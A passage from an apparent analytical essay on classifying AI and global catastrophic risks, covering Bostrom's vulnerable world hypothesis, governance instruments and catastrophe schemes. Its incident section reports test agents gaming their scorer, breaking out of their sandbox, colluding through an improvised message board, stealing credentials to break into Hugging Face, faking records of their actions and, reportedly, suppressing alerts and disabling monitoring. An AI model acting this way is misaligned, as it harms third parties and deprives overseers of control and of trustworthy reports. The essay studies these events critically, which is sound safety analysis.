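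Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had taken control of parts of the company's research systems. A day later the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been cancelled.

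### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions, and Hugging Face's investigators came to a similar view. METR thinks the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. It bases this on the agents' messages and on their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

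Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these make up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they hardly needed an answer key. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, and that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated, without attacking Hugging Face.

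METR's explanation fits this sequence better than OpenAI's, though different agents may have had different aims. METR's evidence is also limited, because the transcripts were so long that it relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says it knows of no important removals beyond those it notes.

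According to METR, the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Those that joined in did so because they expected the attack to help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the others. At least one refused to take part.

### Tracing the causes outward

The evidence gets weaker further back in the causal chain:

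| Link | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' behaviour | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Documented by OpenAI and METR |
| The isolation of the test | The shared package server and its flaws | Documented by OpenAI |
| The training | OpenAI's review of earlier training runs | Documented by OpenAI, but its effect on the attack is partly inferred |
| The company's decisions | OpenAI's record of alerts and responses | Documented by OpenAI, though the reasons for them are less clear |
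| Competition with other developers | The speed of the restart, and a lawsuit's claims about company culture | Inferred |

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the original and received a reward. Such probing became more common during at least one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes this led them to work together through unapproved channels as well.

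No outsider has published a check of this account, because METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for inquiries into root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

The company also had warnings. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to use the package server to reach the internet. Other agents succeeded by 26 May, and an internal team observed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

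On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, even though other staff had identified it.

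The rebuilt server failed because of flaws that OpenAI did not know about, so repairing the known ones more carefully might not have prevented the break-in. Better monitoring probably would have. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had given less attention to research tests. Uber's managers in Tempe similarly had camera footage of their operators but rarely watched it.

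The evidence that competition was a cause is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the server, which could reflect haste or confidence in the repair. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him as blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

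Each side has an interest in its own explanation. A prosecutor can hold one company responsible for its culture, but not for the state of an industry. Bonta's explanation implies that a better-run OpenAI could have avoided the attack, while OpenAI's reply is closer to the structural perspective. Competition might have caused a culture of haste, but showing this would take evidence of what managers knew and feared when they made these decisions, which a trial could produce.

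The lawsuit is the main official account of the incident since October, but it consists of allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. These were not all successful attacks. The complaint also says that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared.

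### An accident that looks like a burglary

The attack counts as an accident in the triad, because nobody at OpenAI intended it and the researchers were running an ordinary test. But to Hugging Face it looked like a burglary, because the intruders used other people's credentials and took private files. Some of them also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small experiments.

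Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A student who breaks into a school office to steal an exam paper may not be trying to break things either, but the break-in is still intentional if the student chose to do it. The triad has difficulty classifying the Hugging Face break-in because, if anything chose it, the agents did, and the triad attributes intent to people.

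"Accident" is still the better label, partly because vetting users and restricting release would have done little to prevent the attack. The users were OpenAI's own staff, and the main model was unreleased.

The label also affects who gets the blame. If the agents counted as free actors who meant to do the harm, then on Hart and Honoré's principles OpenAI's decision to let the test continue in June would be a background condition rather than a cause. Treating the attack as an accident keeps attention on the company's decisions. Bonta calls the attack predictable and dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies".

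However, the word "accident" can lead engineers to underestimate the danger. They often plan for accidents by adding layers of protection and assuming that a fault rarely gets through all of them. The agents were searching for holes and telling one another what they found.

An invented example shows how much sharing discoveries matters. Suppose three barriers separate a test from the internet, and an agent has a one in 100 chance of getting through each. If 1,200 agents each try all three barriers once and share nothing, the chance that any of them gets out is about 0.12 per cent. If 400 agents work on each barrier instead, and all of them can use any way through that one agent finds, the chance that the group gets through all three is about 95 per cent.

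The attack therefore calls for defences designed for intruders, even though an accident caused it. OpenAI's plan includes several independent barriers that must each hold even if another fails, and staff who can stop a test quickly.

### Agents and Bostrom's human actors

The attack is far below Bostrom's threshold of devastation, so it fits none of the types in his vulnerable world scheme. A similar failure by much more capable agents might reach the threshold, and its type would then depend on who counted as an actor. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition assumes actors with a "recognizably human" range of motives, and the agents do not fit this description. METR's account gives no sign that they wanted destruction for its own sake, and their motives were much more alike than those of a human crowd. Of 533 agents using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon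 joined the attack.

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one attack assumes independent decisions, so it fits such a group poorly. *N*, the number able to attack, is also no longer limited by how many people have the skill and the will to do so, since one company can start tens of thousands of agents in a few days.

One solution is to treat the agents as a technology and count only developers as actors. This is closer to Bostrom's text. A devastating escape would then be Type-2a if rivalry had led developers to accept a known risk, and Type-0 otherwise. Counting only developers also puts responsibility on people who can change how a test is run. But it does little to help estimate how likely an attack is, because nobody at OpenAI decided to attack anyone.

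Counting the agents is more useful for that estimate, and it changes one of Bostrom's conclusions. He expects little from improving people's motives. In the earlier example, where the range was four orders of magnitude, halving the apocalyptic residual changed the outcome in only 7 or 8 per cent of cases. A developer may be able to change agents much more than that. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products. A hundredfold reduction covers two of the four orders of magnitude in the example, so it would change the outcome in half of cases.

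This is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests and does not help against someone who runs a capable model without those instructions. The similarity between agents is also a weakness, because if one copy's training fails in some situation, every copy's training may fail there.

Preventive policing is also easier with agents, because a developer can read the reasoning of every agent it runs, which no state can do with its citizens. In July the agents tried to falsify the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning. Developers would be unwise to rely on this. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that it had found internal agents able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

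### Was the problem specific to OpenAI?

If the causes were structural, changing one company would not remove the risk, and similar incidents should occur elsewhere. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed similar cases in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during tests that dated back to April.

These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some may share a narrower cause. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, a mistake that can be fixed without changing the industry's incentives. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, was involved in some of the year's incidents. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

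Incidents at several companies are weaker evidence of structural causes if a shared contractor was responsible for some of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a developer has an 80 per cent chance of such an incident in a year if the causes are structural, and a 20 per cent chance if they lie in each company's own failings. Each independent incident then multiplies the odds in favour of the structural explanation by four. Incidents at four companies would multiply the odds by 256 if all were independent, but by only 16 if one contractor's mistake caused three of them, because those three would count as one.

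OpenAI ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face on its own systems, and the agents escaped through flaws in software that OpenAI hosted, so a contractor's mistake cannot explain the attack itself. Better configuration elsewhere also would not have prevented the escape that California alleges took place on 20 September in one of OpenAI's own training runs.

METR mentions that other developers' agents have also set up improvised message boards in tests. A misconfigured test can give an agent internet access, but it does not explain why agents that were supposed to work alone started to cooperate. Developers train their models in similar ways and reward them for persistence because customers want agents that finish difficult jobs. If that training is the common cause, one developer could still make its own agents less dangerous, as OpenAI's experiments suggest, but its rivals' agents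 would be as likely to break out as before.

Reliance on a shared contractor would also be partly structural. If several developers send their most capable models to the same firm for testing, one error there can affect every developer, however careful each is with its own systems. The firm could correct its configuration quickly, but to reduce the industry's dependence on it, developers would have to pay for more testers or build their own secure facilities.

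## What governance AI risk classifications assume: the European code, the White House accord and the two founding schemes

California could sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face because the state has working courts and an attorney general willing to use them. Most remedies for AI risk depend on such institutions, but a label such as "misuse" or "accident" doesn't show whether they exist. A critic could therefore object that the triad rests on an unstated assumption of adequate governance. Bostrom, by contrast, builds weak governance into his definitions.

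### Where the triad relies on institutions

The charge applies best to the standard remedies for misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment to deter future culprits. Restrictions require inspectors, and punishment requires police who can identify the culprit and a court with jurisdiction over the case. Better engineering also often requires a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit to make companies pay for it.

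These remedies work worst when a government is the user. Suppose a ministry uses face recognition to track down its critics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count this as misuse, because their definition refers to unethical rather than illegal use. But the courts that might punish the ministry belong to the same state.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe address the assumption openly, however. They mention these remedies to criticize officials who look only at the last step before a harm. Within a country, they say, the biggest obstacle to changing incentives tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. Between countries, they add, there is no overarching legitimate authority to implement even an ideal set of rules. An international norm would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and political means of punishing violators,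 and it might still fail.

The triad's definitions also don't depend on any level of governance. A self-driving car that misreads the road causes an accident whether the country has a strict regulator or no government at all. This protects the triad from the charge of assuming a level of governance, but it also makes the labels less informative. A harm that a competent inspector would have prevented gets the same label as one that no existing institution could have stopped. In the Tempe crash, an analyst would see Arizona's weak oversight only by looking beyond the accident to its structural causes.

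The charge is therefore justified against the categories of misuse and accident as officials commonly use them, but not against the triad as a whole. It also has some force against the structural perspective, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's domestic remedy relies on legislatures, agencies and courts whose rules everyone accepts, even if grudgingly. Where these institutions are missing, the perspective can explain the danger but offers little immediate help.

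### Governance in Bostrom's definitions

The definitions of Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. The definition of Type-0 mentions only the "default outcome" of discovering a technology, which makes sense because people in a well-governed world could also overlook a hidden hazard.

The same technology can therefore devastate one world but not another with better policing or global governance. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require stopping invention almost everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers differential technological development, which slows dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into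 enriching uranium with lasers, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bomb material easier to produce. This approach can give a world more time, but it is not enough if defence remains much harder than attack. He also expects little from changing motives, which leaves policing and global governance.

To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI systems analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

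Accuracy would be a harder problem than cost. Bostrom supposes that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the system could wrongly lock up only one innocent person in 10,000 even under that standard. Worldwide, that would still be about 820,000 people.

The global half of Bostrom's remedy would be equally drastic. In the "safe first strike" scenario, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, every state would have to police its population almost perfectly. Bostrom compares a state that refused to do this, perhaps out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

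### Bostrom's own caveats

Bostrom argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not conclude that anyone should build this system. He leaves open whether this reason outweighs the reasons against such measures, and admits that he says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides.

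He does name several. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no independent country would be left to show that another system worked better. Stronger control at home could also make a Type-2a vulnerability worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

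Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they waited for a particular danger to appear. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, and disarmament could have saved over $10 trillion, but decades of effort produced only limited cuts. With a Type-1 vulnerability, the warning might be much shorter. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to kill millions.

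Another option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it largely unused. Bostrom accepts that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on. He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before it operates, but does not claim that such safeguards would work.

He thinks it might be prudent to start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology, a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA for customers, who would then not need their own synthesis machines. This would require much less of governments than a world authority would, but it would protect against fewer dangers.

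### Criticism of the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but finds its definition of the semi-anarchic default condition somewhat problematic. Two of the condition's three features describe what a civilization lacks, and terms such as "governance" and "diverse motivations" might have no clear meaning for beings very different from humans. AI agents have now made this second problem a practical one.

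Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that even if people remain in the default condition, they are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and thinks many technology enthusiasts accept the friendly one without argument.

Neither hypothesis is testable in the usual way, because both cover every technology people might develop. A cheap device that ended civilization would refute the friendly hypothesis, but it would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen still thinks experience can make one hypothesis more plausible. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who knew a lot about explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Such surprises make Nielsen cautious about assuming that nature contains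 no easier route to destruction.

Nielsen also argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. As an extreme example, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, but anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. He has not done detailed calculations to check this.

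This supports Bostrom's decision to make the baseline explicit but also suggests that the baseline is incomplete. His default condition covers policing, global governance and motives, but leaves out hospitals, firefighters and protective technologies. He does allow for protective technology elsewhere, where he counts a vulnerability as closed once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage.

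Nielsen is reluctant to accept the Panopticon and suspects there are alternatives. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong technical and practical safeguards, since mathematics alone cannot guarantee how people will behave. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. But Apple can neither arrest people nor write the laws it operates under, so its record is weak evidence about a system run by people who can do both.

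The Belgrade astronomer Ćirković raises a different objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He says the urn model seems to "beg the question" by treating invention as random. Bostrom calls the world order semi-anarchic and then proposes to police people after a dangerous technology has appeared. Ćirković asks why governments should wait when they could try to direct invention, which is itself disorderly. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, much as "tech trees" in strategy games show which inventions lead to which, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid developing them.

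"Begging the question" overstates the problem. Bostrom's hypothesis applies only if technological development continues, and he discusses how to slow its more dangerous branches. Ćirković describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's policy framework, not criticisms of it. But the urn metaphor makes it easy to forget that governments and companies choose which research to fund.

A map of civilization-destroying technologies would also create problems. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can produce dangerous information, and a complete map would be an extreme case. If it leaked, it could save attackers years of work. Even if it stayed secret, preventing the invention of one of these technologies would mean stopping every laboratory in every country from pursuing it. That would require much of the global governance that Ćirković hopes to avoid.

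Ćirković's other objection, which is more troubling for Bostrom, is that totalitarian rule radicalizes some of its victims and supporters. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance led to totalitarian rule, it could enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to control.

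How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stopped half of all attackers but doubled the number of people who wanted to attack, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. If it stopped 99 per cent, successful attacks would fall to one-fiftieth of their previous number despite the same doubling. The argument is strongest against a half-built Panopticon, which could oppress people without preventing many attacks. Ćirković's evidence for the effect comes partly from fiction, and he calls for further research.

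### Governance between anarchy and the Panopticon

Bostrom says that anarchy is a matter of degree, but a single default condition hides how much the degree matters, because it includes both a state whose police stop nine in ten attackers and one whose police stop none.

Suppose 8,000 people each attempt one attack, and the police stop each of them independently. Depending on the technology, it might take 1,200 successful attackers to devastate civilization, or 120, 12, two or only one, as in Bostrom's earlier range:

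| Share of attackers stopped | Average number who succeed | When civilization is still devastated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | In all five cases |
| 90% | 800 | If it takes 120 attackers or fewer |
| 99% | 80 | If it takes 12 or fewer |
| 99.9% | 8 | Almost always if it takes one or two, and about 11% of the time if it takes 12 |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | About 55% of the time if it takes one, and 19% if it takes two |

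Imperfect policing prevents devastation when causing it requires many attackers. It fails when one success is enough, which is why Bostrom wants extremely high reliability. The objection therefore shows that ordinary improvements in policing could protect people against many technologies, but it does not refute his argument about the worst ones.

Partial governance already works in some fields. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. But plutonium is hard to make, and states control its distribution under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also solved a worldwide coordination problem without a world government. Bostrom acknowledges this success but contrasts it with the slow response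 to global warming and the failure to abolish nuclear weapons.

### Relying on existing institutions

Some people, at the other extreme from Bostrom, expect familiar institutions to cope. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, which would give people time to adapt. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan's slides on the essay summarize the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

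Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean a better ability to deal with unexpected developments. They doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model does not have. For example, a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the user wants to market a product or steal passwords. They would rather improve email filters, browser protections and staff training, which already work against human attackers. For biological weapons, they would rely on the companies that sell and screen the necessary materials.

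"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models in few hands, because it concentrates power and weakens defenders. The paper acknowledges that if superintelligent AI could escape human control, spreading powerful models widely might be disastrous, and that a compromise between restricting models and spreading them might not work well against either danger.

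Narayanan and Kapoor assume that institutions will usually have a chance to catch problems before the stakes become high. In their account, a system that followed instructions dangerously literally would fail in less critical jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They also expect accidents to do most of their damage locally, so a country with weak safety rules would mainly hurt itself. They do not assume that today's regulators are adequate, and they say regulators were slow to respond to social media, where harms are difficult to trace to a company's product.

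The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against both assumptions. Most of the agents ran on a research model that nobody had adopted for any job, and the attack harmed another company. The attack also supports their case for resilience, since Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruders and shut them out. Their view seems more reliable for products that companies introduce gradually than for powerful models in internal tests.

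*AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is normal technology, but argues that their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is not normal. If attackers are about to become much more capable, slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous.

### The European code

The European Union relies on regulators with legal powers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act; other developers must show compliance another way. When the code opened for signature, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

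Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm,** including models that make it easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control,** in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence,** meaning large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation,** in which a model helps distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

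Three of these are mainly misuse in the triad's terms, and loss of control is closest to accident. Developers also have to look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These can include structural harms such as concentration of power, but the code gives developers more discretion over them.

The code separately lists sources of risk. Some are capabilities of the model, such as skill at finding software flaws. Others are propensities, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. A third group concerns the model's surroundings, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the number and motives of people who might misuse it. An assessor who follows this list asks both how a harm could arise, which is the triad's central question, and how many people could cause it, which is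 the central question of Bostrom's scheme.

Developers do most of the assessment and send reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

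For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If the developer thought it had a one in five chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $300 million, or about two days' revenue. A fine alone might therefore not deter a company that expected to gain a decisive lead by releasing a model early. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent, if the AI Office had enough skilled staff to justify such an order and the Commission was willing to issue it.

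The EU's powers are also limited because the Commission can remove a model from Europe but cannot prevent the developer from using it elsewhere. When a danger spreads across borders, this leaves the gap between states that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

### The White House accord

The United States chose a lighter approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

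The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They will also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will carry out its own assessment.
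4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversee the repairs.

The listed dangers cover misuse and accidents but not competition between the signatories, which might tempt all of them to weaken their controls. However, the companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

Enforcement of the White House accord rests almost entirely with the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. So each company can presumably choose an auditor and agree with it on what to test.

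Companies in finance also hire their own auditors, but the law requires the audit, a regulator inspects the auditors, and investors can sue over false accounts. The accord's arrangement looks similar but lacks this legal support. A company that falsely claimed to be keeping its promises might still face action for deceiving customers or investors, but that would enforce a safety rule only indirectly.

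The accord is one part of American governance. In June, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Another order, signed on the same day as the accord, gave officials until 28 November to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". The accord's signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, so the accord could become the basis for binding rules.

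The two instruments would apply differently to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The AI Act excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, and most of the agents in July ran on an internal research model. The Commission's powers therefore might not have applied to that model even if they had been in force. The accord covers training and unintended hacking, but relies on OpenAI's own staff, auditor and board to ensure that the company complies.

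## Schemes for global catastrophes in general: origin, spread and failed prevention

The European code and the White House accord mostly aim to stop AI from starting a disaster. A disaster's severity also depends on how far the damage spreads and how quickly people recover. Neither the vulnerable world scheme nor the triad has a category for these factors, but researchers who study global catastrophes of every kind, including asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, have built schemes that cover them.

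### What fails and how the failure spreads

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts events that could kill a significant share of humanity by the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the reasons people do not prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In the paper's example of an asteroid strike, the critical system is the food supply. The failure spreads through a cloud of dust that blocks sunlight worldwide, and prevention fails because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

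The critical systems range from physical conditions and the human body to ecosystems and the networks that supply food, healthcare and electricity. Failures can spread through natural processes such as ocean currents, through human networks such as airlines, or through replicators, which are things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and some ideas. A modern pandemic combines a replicator with a human network.

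Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or systems larger than any one institution. Avin and colleagues cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

The main advantage of this approach is that it groups dangers with different origins but similar effects. An asteroid, a giant volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could each darken the sky for years and ruin harvests, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. An analyst who sorted these dangers only by origin could easily miss this shared remedy. Avin and colleagues warn, however, that a measure does not deserve priority merely because it applies to several risks, since its cost and effectiveness matter too.

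The table classifies eight scenarios, but only by critical systems and spread. Adding failures of prevention would have split each scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that nobody caught early because governments had neglected animal health calls for different policies from one that began with a laboratory escape. Of the three axes, failure of prevention is the closest to the triad's question about causes.

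### Who starts a catastrophe and what they know

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides a catastrophe into stages and matches each stage with a layer of defence. Prevention acts on the origin. Response acts on scaling, the growth of the damage into a global catastrophe. Resilience acts on the endgame, in which a global catastrophe either kills everyone or leaves survivors who can rebuild. Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly.

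They class asteroids and other dangers outside human control as natural risks. They sort the rest by how many people it takes to cause the harm and what those people know:

| People needed | They do not foresee the harm | They foresee it but do not intend it | They intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Unseen risk, such as a physics experiment with a hidden hazard | Accident, such as an engineered pathogen escaping from a laboratory | Malicious risk, such as terrorists releasing a pathogen |
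| Many | Latent risk, such as burning coal before anyone understood global warming | Commons risk, such as burning coal afterwards | Conflict risk, such as a war |

Intent increases from left to right. Malicious risk corresponds to misuse in the triad. Unseen risk and accident divide the triad's accident category by whether anybody foresaw the harm. Krueger argued that a known side effect is not an accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "accident" in almost the opposite way, for unintended harm that people knew was possible.

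Incentives matter most in commons risk, where each person gains from an activity and others bear much of the damage, as in Type-2b. They also matter in conflict risk, where the people fighting a war intend harm, but usually as a means to something else, and might all be better off with a settlement they fail to reach.

The row for small groups has no equivalent category for incentives. A developer launching a risky AI system because it feared a rival would be classed as an accident, as would a laboratory worker dropping a vial. That category does not capture the rivalry that makes the developer's case Type-2a for Bostrom and structural for Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly allow for this by noting that prevention can be a commons problem if everyone leaves others to pay for it.

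The rows also differ from Bostrom's capability distribution because they are based on the number of people needed to cause a harm, not the number able to cause it. A pathogen that only ten laboratories could make and one that any biology student could make would both be malicious risks from a small group. For Bostrom, the second could be a Type-1 vulnerability because so many people could make it.

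A risk can also change category as people learn more. In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used the scheme to classify an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. They called this an unseen risk, on the grounds that nobody knew of an algorithm that could behave this way. The heads of leading AI companies have since publicly warned of extinction from AI, so "accident" now seems the better label, although the danger itself may not have changed.

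### Scaling and endgame

The scheme sorts risks into three categories by how they scale. A "large" risk, such as an asteroid strike, does global damage before anyone can respond. A "leverage" risk, such as a nuclear launch ordered by a handful of people, grows in a few big steps. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many smaller steps, so people have more chances to stop it and gain a lot by acting early.

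In the endgame, a catastrophe may kill everyone directly because it is everywhere, because people carry it with them, or because somebody is trying to reach every survivor. It may also kill them indirectly, by ruining the environment or destroying an ability that people need in the long run.

Two nuclear war scenarios show why the stages need separate labels. In the first, a false alarm starts the war, and smoke from burning cities causes a long winter in which nobody can grow food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class its origin as an accident and its endgame as a loss of habitat. In the second, a conventional war escalates and people survive, but civilization never recovers and a later disaster destroys what is left. Here the origin is conflict and the endgame is a loss of capability. Better warning systems would help prevent the first war. Food that grows without sunlight would do little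 for survivors of the second, who would lack tools and organization.

### Multiplying the three chances

To cause extinction, a risk has to get past all three layers of defence. Let *c* be the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. The overall chance is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

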